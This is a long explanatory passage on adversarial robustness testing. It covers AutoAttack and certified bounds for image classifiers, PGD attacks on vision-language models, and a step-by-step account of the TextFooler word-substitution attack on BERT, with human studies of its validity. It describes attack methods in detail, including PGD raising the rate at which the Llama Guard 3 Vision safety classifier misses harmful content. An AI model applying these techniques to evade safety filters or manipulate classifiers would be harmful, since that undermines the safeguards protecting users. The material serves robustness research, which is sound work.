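The fit helped them allocate computation better. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. But the formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level, which they estimate to be human performance, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their record network. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

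An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, and this one assumes current training methods. A better method could change the curve, so the estimate is a stronger argument against relying on scale alone than against further progress.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy under AutoAttack is also about 90%, because around 10% of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. One picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it.

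This undermines the assumption behind the 8/255 budget, that no permitted change alters the correct answer. If a tenth of the altered images no longer match their labels, a classifier that agreed with people on every image would score about 90%. The leading network's 75% would then be about 15 points below the practical maximum, rather than 25 points below 100%.

The problem may also grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial images fooled people more often when the attacked network had been made robust. They argue that attacks should produce only images that still fit the original label. The CIFAR-10 record has since risen by little more than one percentage point, to the 75.28% reported above.

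### Is the full set of attacks worth its cost?

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoAttack with some of its attacks removed, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three adversarially trained networks. The two APGD attacks found nearly every adversarial example that the full set found. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, but on one network it increased the average number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image and the running time from 9 minutes to 41.

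On a fourth network, which masked its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 76% to 87%. Melis and colleagues therefore limit their doubts about the need for the full set of attacks to networks that don't mask their gradients. A tester may not know in advance whether a network does, and the last two attacks are included partly to find out. The result may also not extend to other datasets. On MNIST, Square Attack did better than the other three attacks on nearly every network that Croce and Hein tested, including the one from Mądry and colleagues.

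The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attacks. Cinà and colleagues found APGD among the strongest attacks they compared, with near-optimal results from its original code and from the AdvLib library, but the version in ART, another widely used library, scored only 26%. The score compares each attack only with the best combined result, so it can reveal a bad implementation but not a weakness that all the attacks share.

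Doldo and colleagues reduce the computation PGD needs by stopping a run when it begins to repeat itself. In the one-pixel example, a run with steps of 0.25 does so at its third step, and stopping there doesn't change the result.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the attack's objective. As Cevher pointed out, raising the cross-entropy loss does not always cause an error. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 images for which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, even though PGD's images had a higher average loss. Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) first lowers the probability of the correct class. It then suppresses the second-largest probability, the third-largest and so on, to concentrate the probability in a single wrong class. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190 images.

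On eight adversarially trained networks, SDM's success rate averaged 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 percentage points. On a large ImageNet network, at twice the usual budget, SDM reached a 70.3% success rate in 3.1 hours on one graphics processor, while AutoAttack reached 70.5% in 112 hours.

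That makes SDM a promising substitute for the APGD part of AutoAttack. There is less reason to drop Square Attack, since SDM, like APGD, depends on gradients, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on defences that mask them. They also chose SDM's schedule by trial on some of the networks used in the comparison, and acknowledge that new designs or datasets may need manual tuning, which AutoAttack was meant to eliminate.

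### Can a shifted FGSM attack break these models?

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, report that a simple change to FGSM compromises models that resist ordinary FGSM, including models that withstand AutoAttack. The attack computes the usual FGSM perturbation and transforms it slightly before adding it to the image.

If the transformed perturbation still changes no pixel value by more than ε, this result means that AutoAttack has missed adversarial examples and its scores are too high. A perturbation that exceeds ε would not make the scores wrong, because they describe only changes within that limit. Moving an FGSM pattern sideways by a few pixels would keep every change within ε, but adding a constant to the pattern or rescaling it might not.

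Amerehi and Healy conclude that current defences may generalise poorly beyond the threat models they assume, which suggests that their attack goes outside the usual limits. Unless the attack is shown to use the same perturbation budget as AutoAttack, the result is better evidence that defences are robust only to a narrow range of attacks than that AutoAttack's scores are wrong. The result can matter in practice either way, because real attackers do not have to stay within ε.

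### What a proof adds

All these attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. One simple method calculates the range of values that each part of a network can take.

Suppose a classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong class is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels. The pixels start at 0.5 and 0.2, and an attack can change each by at most 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the difference is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Because the difference is always positive, the classifier is right for every permitted perturbation, including those that no attack has tried.

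In a deep network the method repeats this calculation layer by layer. The ranges usually become wider than necessary because the method ignores that some combinations of values cannot occur together. It may then fail to prove that an image is safe even when no adversarial example exists. Croce and colleagues note that certified bounds are often well below true robust accuracy, especially for networks trained without certification. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by their accuracy under attack.

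When a proven lower bound and the upper bound from an attack are close, they nearly determine a model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network from 2020 whose robust accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true figure lies between the two, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. An attack in the network's original paper had left 96.38%, so without AutoAttack the range would have been nearly five times as wide. Croce and Hein also found certified defences uncompetitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, so this precision on simple digits does not carry over to photographs.

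### PGD on vision-language models

RobustBench covers classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Many newer systems, called vision-language models, answer questions about an image in words, and no ranking of them has the same standing. In December 2025 Fox and colleagues tested two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions. They used PGD to alter the images and left the questions unchanged.

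| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Points lost | Llama accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 33.0% | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 31.4% | 10.2 |

(Llama's clean accuracy in the last run was 41.6%.)

Fox and colleagues consider Llama more robust than LLaVA because it lost fewer points at large perturbation budgets. However, Llama answered far fewer questions correctly before the attack. At 8/255, it lost 23% of its original accuracy, while LLaVA lost 10%. Llama's clean score was also well below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, had reported, probably because of how the test formatted the questions or processed the images.

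Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at a budget of 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, which suggests that the attack was weak. Under a working attack, accuracy should not rise with the budget. Sampling error of three or four points may explain some of the rise, but the attack also used only 5 to 30 steps and ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which can round to zero small gradients that 32-bit arithmetic would keep.

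At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some answers may be easy to guess from the question alone, and the scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct one. Even so, these figures are loose upper bounds on robustness.

Fox and colleagues also review attacks that were much more effective. One team used a version of PGD to make a LLaVA model produce outputs of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens images and text for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

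## How does TextFooler work, and why was it adopted for testing text classifiers?

FGSM and PGD need values that an attacker can change by a small amount, such as the brightness of a pixel. A sentence has no such values, and a reader can see every change to it, so TextFooler replaces whole words. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's output, then swaps those for near-synonyms until the classification changes. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, classified "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", BERT classified the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

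### Why small steps fail on words

A text classifier typically stores a vector for each word in its vocabulary, often a few hundred numbers long, and backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But an FGSM step from a word's vector almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

Suppose "good" has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and the nearest other word, "great", has (1.3, 0.9). A step of 0.03 in each coordinate leads to (1.03, 0.53), which is still much closer to "good" than to "great", so rounding to the nearest word gives back the original sentence. A step long enough to reach "great" may be too large for the straight-line approximation behind FGSM to hold.

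Text also requires different limits on the attacker. Image attacks rely on people not noticing small changes to many pixels, but people can notice any change to text, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Even replacing every word with a close neighbour tends to produce odd-looking sentences. A single replacement can also reverse the meaning. If an attacker changes "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie", the classifier *should* change its answer, so the result is not an adversarial example.

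An attack on text therefore has to select a few words and find replacements that don't change the correct label. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a 20-word review with 50 possible replacements for each word has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴.

### Gradient flips and genetic search

Two earlier attacks dealt with this problem in different ways. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient but used it only to rank replacements. HotFlip represents a text as a table of ones and zeros. Each position in the text has one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol that is there and a 0 for all the others. Replacing symbol a with symbol b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

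∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. HotFlip then combines replacements in stages, keeping only the most promising combinations at each stage.

This worked well on a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. By changing at most a tenth of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong class. HotFlip did much worse when replacing whole words. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar vector and the same part of speech as the old one, and they left stop words (common function words such as "the") unchanged. With one or two replacements per review, they found adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got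 right. TextFooler later achieved far higher success rates, but it did not limit the number of replacements.

HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients. Alzantot and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which evolves a set of candidate solutions without gradients. Their attack makes 60 altered copies of a text and queries the model for its confidence in the wrong label on each copy. It then picks pairs of copies, favouring those where this confidence is higher, combines their words at random into a new text and replaces one more word. The attack repeats this for up to 20 generations.

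On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the genetic attack fooled a small neural network on 97% of the reviews it had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Twenty volunteers labelled a sample of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The attack was slow, averaging 43.5 seconds per review when it succeeded. A simpler version, which picked words at random and greedily replaced them one at a time, succeeded on only 52% of the reviews.

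TextFooler is also greedy, but it chooses the order of the words much more carefully.

### Word vectors that separate synonyms from opposites

TextFooler finds its replacements by looking for words with similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Ordinary word vectors are poorly suited to finding synonyms, because they reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar ones. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". An attack that replaced "expensive" with "inexpensive" would often change the correct label.

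Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjusted existing vectors to correct this. They took 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from two dictionaries of word relations, and used gradient descent to lower the sum of three penalties. With d standing for one minus the cosine similarity, the penalties are:

- For each pair of antonyms, 1 − d, or zero once the two vectors are at least at right angles.
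- For each pair of synonyms, d, which pulls the two vectors together.
- For each pair of words that were close neighbours originally, the amount by which d has grown. This preserves what the vectors had already captured.

Suppose two antonyms start with a cosine similarity of 0.7. Their distance d is 0.3 and their penalty is 0.7, so the procedure pushes them apart. Two synonyms with the same similarity have a penalty of 0.3. The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

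After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The neighbours were better, but not all were synonyms. "Afford" is a different part of speech, and the neighbours of "British" still included "London" and "BBC". Counter-fitting also does not address a weakness that Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. Each word has only one vector, even if it has several meanings, so a neighbour often matches the wrong meaning.

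### The algorithm

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. The attack starts with a text X that the model classifies correctly. Let F_Y(X) be the model's confidence in the correct label Y, and let X∖w be X with the word w deleted.

1. Compute an importance score I for each word. If the model's answer is still Y after the deletion, I = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w). If the answer changes to another label Z, add the rise in confidence in Z, so that I = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].
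2. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest and remove the stop words.
3. Take the next word in the list and collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. Each must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (TextAttack, the library through which many researchers run the attack, sets this at 0.5).
4. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the sentence-similarity score is too low. This score is the cosine similarity between two vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a single vector.
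6. Query the model with each version that is left. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop.
7. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers F_Y the most, provided that it lowers it at all. Go back to line 3. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

Line 5 of the published pseudocode compares each new version with the text as altered so far, not with the original. Several small shifts in meaning can therefore add up without any single replacement failing the check.

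None of these lines uses a gradient, so a defence that only makes gradients useless would not stop the attack. But TextFooler does need confidence scores. If a service returned only the label, most words would tie with an importance of zero, because deleting a word would have no visible effect unless the label changed. The choice in line 7 would also be arbitrary, because every unsuccessful candidate would look equally good.

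The greedy search keeps the number of queries manageable. For a text of n words, the attack needs one query for the original, n for the deletions and at most 50n for the replacements. A 20-word review therefore needs at most 1,021 queries, compared with the 10³⁴ possible versions of it.

### A worked example

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler on the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. Both sentences are real, but the scores and rejected candidates below are invented to show the steps.

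Suppose the model gives the original sentence a negative score of 0.96 and a positive score of 0.04. TextFooler deletes each of the twelve words in turn. These are the results for five of them.

| Word deleted | Negative score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.42 | 1.08 |
| situations | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| totally | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| estranged | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| characters | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Deleting "contrived" changes the classifier's prediction to positive, so the word's importance is the fall in the negative score (0.54) plus the rise in the positive score (also 0.54). With two labels, the fall and the rise are always equal, so the change in score is counted twice for any word whose deletion changes the prediction.

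The attack now replaces words in this order. Suppose that two candidates for each word pass the filters.

| Word | Candidate | Negative score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | engineered | 0.74 | kept |
| contrived | artificial | 0.85 | rejected |
| situations | circumstances | 0.61 | kept |
| situations | cases | 0.69 | rejected |
| totally | fully | 0.46 | label changes, similarity 0.93, kept |
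| totally | wholly | 0.41 | label changes, similarity 0.90, rejected |

TextFooler picks "engineered" and "circumstances" because they lower the negative score the most. For the last word, both candidates make the model answer "positive", so TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closer to the original. It chooses "fully", although "wholly" lowers the score further. The attack has used 19 queries: one for the original, twelve for the deletions and six for the candidates.

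TextFooler does not revisit its earlier replacements, so it may change more words than necessary. For example, "engineered" and "fully" might have been enough without "circumstances". It may also fail on a text for which a different combination of replacements would succeed.

### The original results

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier, the strongest of which was BERT, on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each dataset. The datasets included film reviews (single sentences in MR, whole reviews in IMDB), business reviews (Yelp), news items in four topics (AG News), and real and fake news articles. In SNLI, each item is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI has the same task with more varied texts.

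| Dataset | Average length in words | BERT's accuracy before | After attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
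| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

On IMDB, the attack fooled BERT on 85% of the reviews it had first classified correctly, by changing about 13 words in a review of average length. On SNLI, it needed to change only one or two words. The number of queries rose roughly in line with the length of the text, which for SNLI means the length of the second sentence.

The two older kinds of network, which had no pretraining apart from their word vectors, did even worse. Their accuracy on IMDB fell from about 90% to 0.3% and 0.0%, and the attack changed fewer words than it did against BERT. Pretraining had therefore made BERT somewhat harder to fool, but still far from robust. The fake news classifiers kept the most accuracy, because the attack could easily make them label a real article as fake but could rarely make them label a fake one as real.

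TextFooler also had higher reported success rates than the genetic attack, at 99.7% against 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI. These figures are not directly comparable, because Alzantot and colleagues had tested the genetic attack on their own networks and under tighter limits. Their attack considered only eight neighbours for each word and could change at most 20% of the words in a review, or 25% in SNLI.

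Morris and colleagues later ran both attacks on the same models. Against BERT on SNLI, TextFooler succeeded on 96.3% of texts and the genetic attack on 74.9%, and TextFooler changed fewer words. Part of the gap still comes from the rules for replacing words, because they used a version of the genetic attack with a stricter check on whether each new word fits its context.

### Which parts of the attack matter

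Jin and colleagues measured the effect of the importance ranking by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy with ranking | With random choice |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG News | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 59.2% |

TextFooler is effective mostly because it selects the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. Replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms lowers accuracy far less, just as random noise rarely fools an image classifier.

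The sentence-similarity check made much less difference to the attack's success. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. The check prevented some absurd replacements. In a review that mentioned "melrose place", the full attack replaced "place" with "spot", but without the check it used "mise". On SNLI, removing the check lowered accuracy only from 4.0% to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. SNLI sentences are short enough for one word to decide the answer, so the check is weakest where a bad replacement is most likely to change the correct label.

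### The human check

The automatic checks cannot establish that the original label still fits an altered text, so Jin and colleagues also used human judges. They took 100 adversarial examples from MR, made against one of the older networks, and 100 from SNLI, made against BERT. Two native English speakers completed each task.

| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
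| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of the original text, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered text, from 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |

For the similarity score, the judges called each pair similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

Invalid examples make a classifier look less robust than it is, as do altered images that no longer fit their labels. The attack on SNLI lowered BERT's accuracy by 85.4 points, to 4%. If 15% of the successful attacks were invalid, accuracy after the attack would be about 17%, and BERT would still have failed on most of the texts. But the estimate rests on two judges and 100 examples, and later human studies were less favourable to TextFooler.

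Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in TextFooler's replacements. Some replacements fit a different sense of the word, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Others break the grammar, such as "A man with headphones is motorcycle" in place of "biking". The third kind reads well but changes the correct answer. For example, a sentence saying that a kid with a red hat is running implies that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running". The same replacement would not change the correct label for a film review, so whether two words are interchangeable depends on the task.

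### TextAttack and the spread of TextFooler

TextFooler appeared soon after BERT had raised accuracy on many language tasks. Jin and colleagues noted that almost nobody had attacked BERT on text classification, and they presented TextFooler as a simple but strong baseline that later researchers could compare their own methods with. They also published their code, trained models and test texts, so others could repeat the attack without rebuilding it.

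The TextAttack library made this even easier. Before 2020, most attacks on text had their own code, and researchers tested them on different models and data. Morris and colleagues, including Di Jin from the TextFooler paper, split every attack into four parts. The *goal* defines success, the *transformation* generates possible changes, the *constraints* rule some of them out, and the *search method* determines which changes to try and in what order.

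| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack | HotFlip on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted vectors | 8 nearest words in counter-fitted vectors | Words with the highest estimated loss |
| Constraints | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Word similarity, share of words changed, fit with the context | Word similarity, part of speech, at most two words changed |
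| Search | Greedy, most important word first | Genetic algorithm | Beam search, which keeps the ten best combinations |

This breakdown shows that TextFooler and the genetic attack draw their replacements from the same kind of vectors but differ in their constraints and search methods. It also lets a researcher replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. For example, TextFooler becomes an attack on translation systems if its goal changes from a wrong label to a translation in which every word is different.

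TextAttack's first release covered 16 attacks and came with 82 trained models. The first worked example in its instructions, *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, runs TextFooler against BERT on film reviews with a single line. A tester no longer has to choose the word vectors, for instance, because TextAttack's code specifies counter-fitted versions of PARAGRAM-SL999, a set of vectors that already emphasised similarity of meaning.

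Two reports of accuracy "under TextFooler" can describe somewhat different attacks, so their scores are not always comparable, even with a shared implementation. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on their own BERT models and compared its success rates with those in the original paper. Their rates were close to the original on MR (88.7% against 86.7%) and SNLI (96.3% against 95.5%), but differed more on AG News (79.5% against 86.7%) and IMDB (100% against 85.0%), although their IMDB figure comes from only 100 reviews. Both the models and some of the settings differed. TextAttack's version compares sentences within a window of 15 words and skips this check on shorter texts, where only the checks on individual words apply.

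### Use in 2026

Researchers still use TextFooler as a routine test, although BERT is now an old model and stronger attacks exist. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of altered texts against four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, a stricter variant of it and two other word-replacement attacks. They used an existing benchmark, built with TextAttack, to compare their detector with earlier ones. This helps explain why old attacks stay in use, since a new defence without a TextFooler score would be hard to compare with earlier defences.

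Their detector looks for the five words that seem most out of place, hides them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. When set to flag 10% of unaltered texts, it caught between 97.5% and 99.1% of TextFooler's examples. The replacements may therefore be easier to spot than the early human ratings suggest, at least for a model trained to find substituted words.

Researchers can also build new attacks in the TextAttack library. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) built a genetic attack in it for *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, using the library's counter-fitted vectors to propose replacement words. In their best case, the attack lowered a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest words, lowered it to 27.6%. The genetic attack changed nearly twice as many words as BAE.

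Some recent work uses TextFooler only as a secondary test. In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that classify linked texts, such as scientific papers that cite one another. Their main text attack used a large language model to rewrite whole texts, and TextFooler appears only in the appendix. They also mistakenly call TextFooler "gradient-based", though it needs only the model's scores.

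*DecisionRobust* (2026) tests a decision-making model called Jev with eight text-editing attacks, including TextFooler. Charmer, a newer attack, had the highest success rate on each of the four groups of texts where the benchmark ran all eight. Some attacks rank differently when the success rate counts only examples whose correct label stayed the same after the edit. On one group of texts, TextFooler had a higher raw success rate than DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them, but a substantially lower rate when only those examples counted.

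## Do TextFooler's word replacements keep the meaning of the text?

Readers can usually still tell whether a review is positive or negative after TextFooler has changed it, but many of the replacements alter the meaning, and the resulting text often looks odd. In one test, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT's classification switched from positive to negative. Most people would presumably still call the new version positive, but fewer would agree that it means the same as the original, and many would suspect that a computer had changed it.

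Researchers have studied whether readers give the altered text the same label, whether they think it means the same thing, and whether it looks human-written. Some call an example "valid" if it keeps its label, others if it keeps its meaning, which helps to explain why estimates of the share of TextFooler's examples that are valid range from about 4% to 86%. An adversarial example only has to keep its correct label, but attack designers usually aim to keep the meaning as well, because a text that means the same will nearly always have the same label.

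### Do readers still give the original label?

The largest study found that TextFooler rarely changes the label of a review. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered reviews one at a time, judged their sentiment, and guessed whether a computer had altered them. They later compared altered reviews with the originals and rated how well the meaning was kept, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

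| Texts | Readers chose the right sentiment | Readers thought a computer had altered the text | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS (dictionary synonyms) | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

The 2.9-point difference between TextFooler's texts and unaltered ones is not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that TextFooler never changes the label. The nine attacks share the altered texts about equally, so TextFooler's figure is based on roughly 210 answers, and the true drop could be as large as 8 points. Even so, most of its examples in this study keep their original label, as adversarial examples must.

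An attack can do well on one of the three questions and badly on another. BAE's texts aroused the least suspicion of the attacks in the table, but readers identified their sentiment barely more often than by guessing. BAE gets its replacements from BERT, which predicts words that fit the context even if they change the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in a film review.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only sentiment. A review often gives several clues to the writer's opinion, so a reader can work out the label even if one word is wrong. In the original human check, TextFooler's edits preserved the label less often for SNLI's short sentence pairs than for reviews. Some of its edits in the 2026 DecisionRobust benchmark also changed the correct label.

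### Do readers agree that the meaning is the same?

On average, readers are unsure whether TextFooler's replacements keep the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran TextFooler against BERT on film and business reviews and took 100 successful examples from each of three datasets. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree").

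The original human check by Jin and colleagues gave film reviews a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1, while the later rating is only 0.59 on the same scale. The two checks used different examples and judges, and they also asked different questions. Jin and colleagues asked about similarity, and two sentences that share most of their words are similar in an ordinary sense, even if the one word that differs reverses the point. Morris and colleagues warn that a ready-made Mechanical Turk form with ratings from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar" favours synonym attacks for the same reason.

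Workers can also misunderstand a question about meaning. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. In a first trial, many workers agreed that it does for "good" and "bad", apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The team added a note with an example explaining that fitting the context was not enough, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs.

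Workers also rated replacements lower when they saw them in context. On a scale from 1 to 7, TextFooler's replacements averaged 3.88 when workers saw only the two words and 3.47 when they saw them in an 11-word fragment. The drop was larger for PWWS, from 3.83 to 2.70. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense, but does not check which sense the text uses, so it can choose a synonym that is wrong in the sentence.

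### How many attacks contain only good replacements?

Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning of the text. They based this estimate on people's ratings of single word replacements, not of whole altered texts.

Five workers rated each of 100 TextFooler replacements in context. Only 24 averaged above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid if every replacement in it averages above 5. If each replacement independently has a 0.24 probability of meeting this threshold, the probability that all *i* replacements in a text meet it is 0.24ⁱ.

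| Words replaced | Probability that all are acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.24² ≈ 6% |
| 3 | 0.24³ ≈ 1.4% |
| 9 | 0.24⁹ ≈ 0.0003% |

TextFooler changes about nine words on average in an AG News item. For an overall figure, Hauser and colleagues weighted the probability for each number of changed words by the share of attacks that changed that many. If, for example, 15% of attacks changed one word, 10% changed two and the rest changed nine, the estimate would be 0.15 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.0576, or about 4.2%, nearly all of it from the texts with a single replacement.

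The replacements in a text are not independent. Some texts may be full of words with close synonyms, while others have almost none. In the extreme case, where the replacements in each text were all good or all bad, 24% of attacks would be valid, however many words they changed.

Hauser and colleagues expect the true figure to be below 4%, because a reader who accepts two changes separately may reject them together. They also point out that TextFooler chooses its last replacement for similarity, so the earlier ones are probably worse than average. Unequal probabilities have a lower product than equal ones with the same average. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.08 average 0.24, but their product is 3%, while two probabilities of 0.24 give 6%. However, most of the estimate comes from attacks that need only one replacement, and that replacement is probably better than average because it is also the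 last.

The 4% is therefore a rough figure, and the sample of 100 replacements adds to the uncertainty. But even in the extreme case, where the replacements in each text are either all good or all bad, about three quarters of attacks would fall below the threshold. This is compatible with the 86% in the larger survey, because replacing "great" with "gargantuan" could fail the test of meaning and still leave the review positive.

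### Can readers tell that a computer changed the text?

Two studies with different participants had similar results. Morris and colleagues showed workers a mix of original and altered film reviews and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They labelled 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals as computer-altered. The corresponding figures in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey were 61.5% and 21.4%.

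Suspicious readers will flag some unaltered texts, so not every flag on a TextFooler text means the reader spotted a real sign of alteration. If readers who spot no real sign flag TextFooler's texts at the same rate as originals, then readers spotted a real sign in about 47% of TextFooler's texts in the first study and 51% in the second. Both surveys told people to look for alterations, so readers without a warning might notice fewer.

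Readers were worse at identifying which words had changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants found 45% of the changed words in the TextFooler examples that they thought a computer had altered. They found 55% when they knew how many words to look for.

Grammatical errors are one cause of suspicion. Morris and colleagues checked the texts with LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, and found more errors after the attack than before it in half of TextFooler's examples. Some were mistakes that people rarely make, such as putting "a" or "an" before a plural. Across 3,115 examples from TextFooler and the genetic attack, that mistake rose from 20 cases to 294. TextFooler's part-of-speech filter misses some errors because TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other. In one review, "forces us to confront" became "vigour we to confronted".

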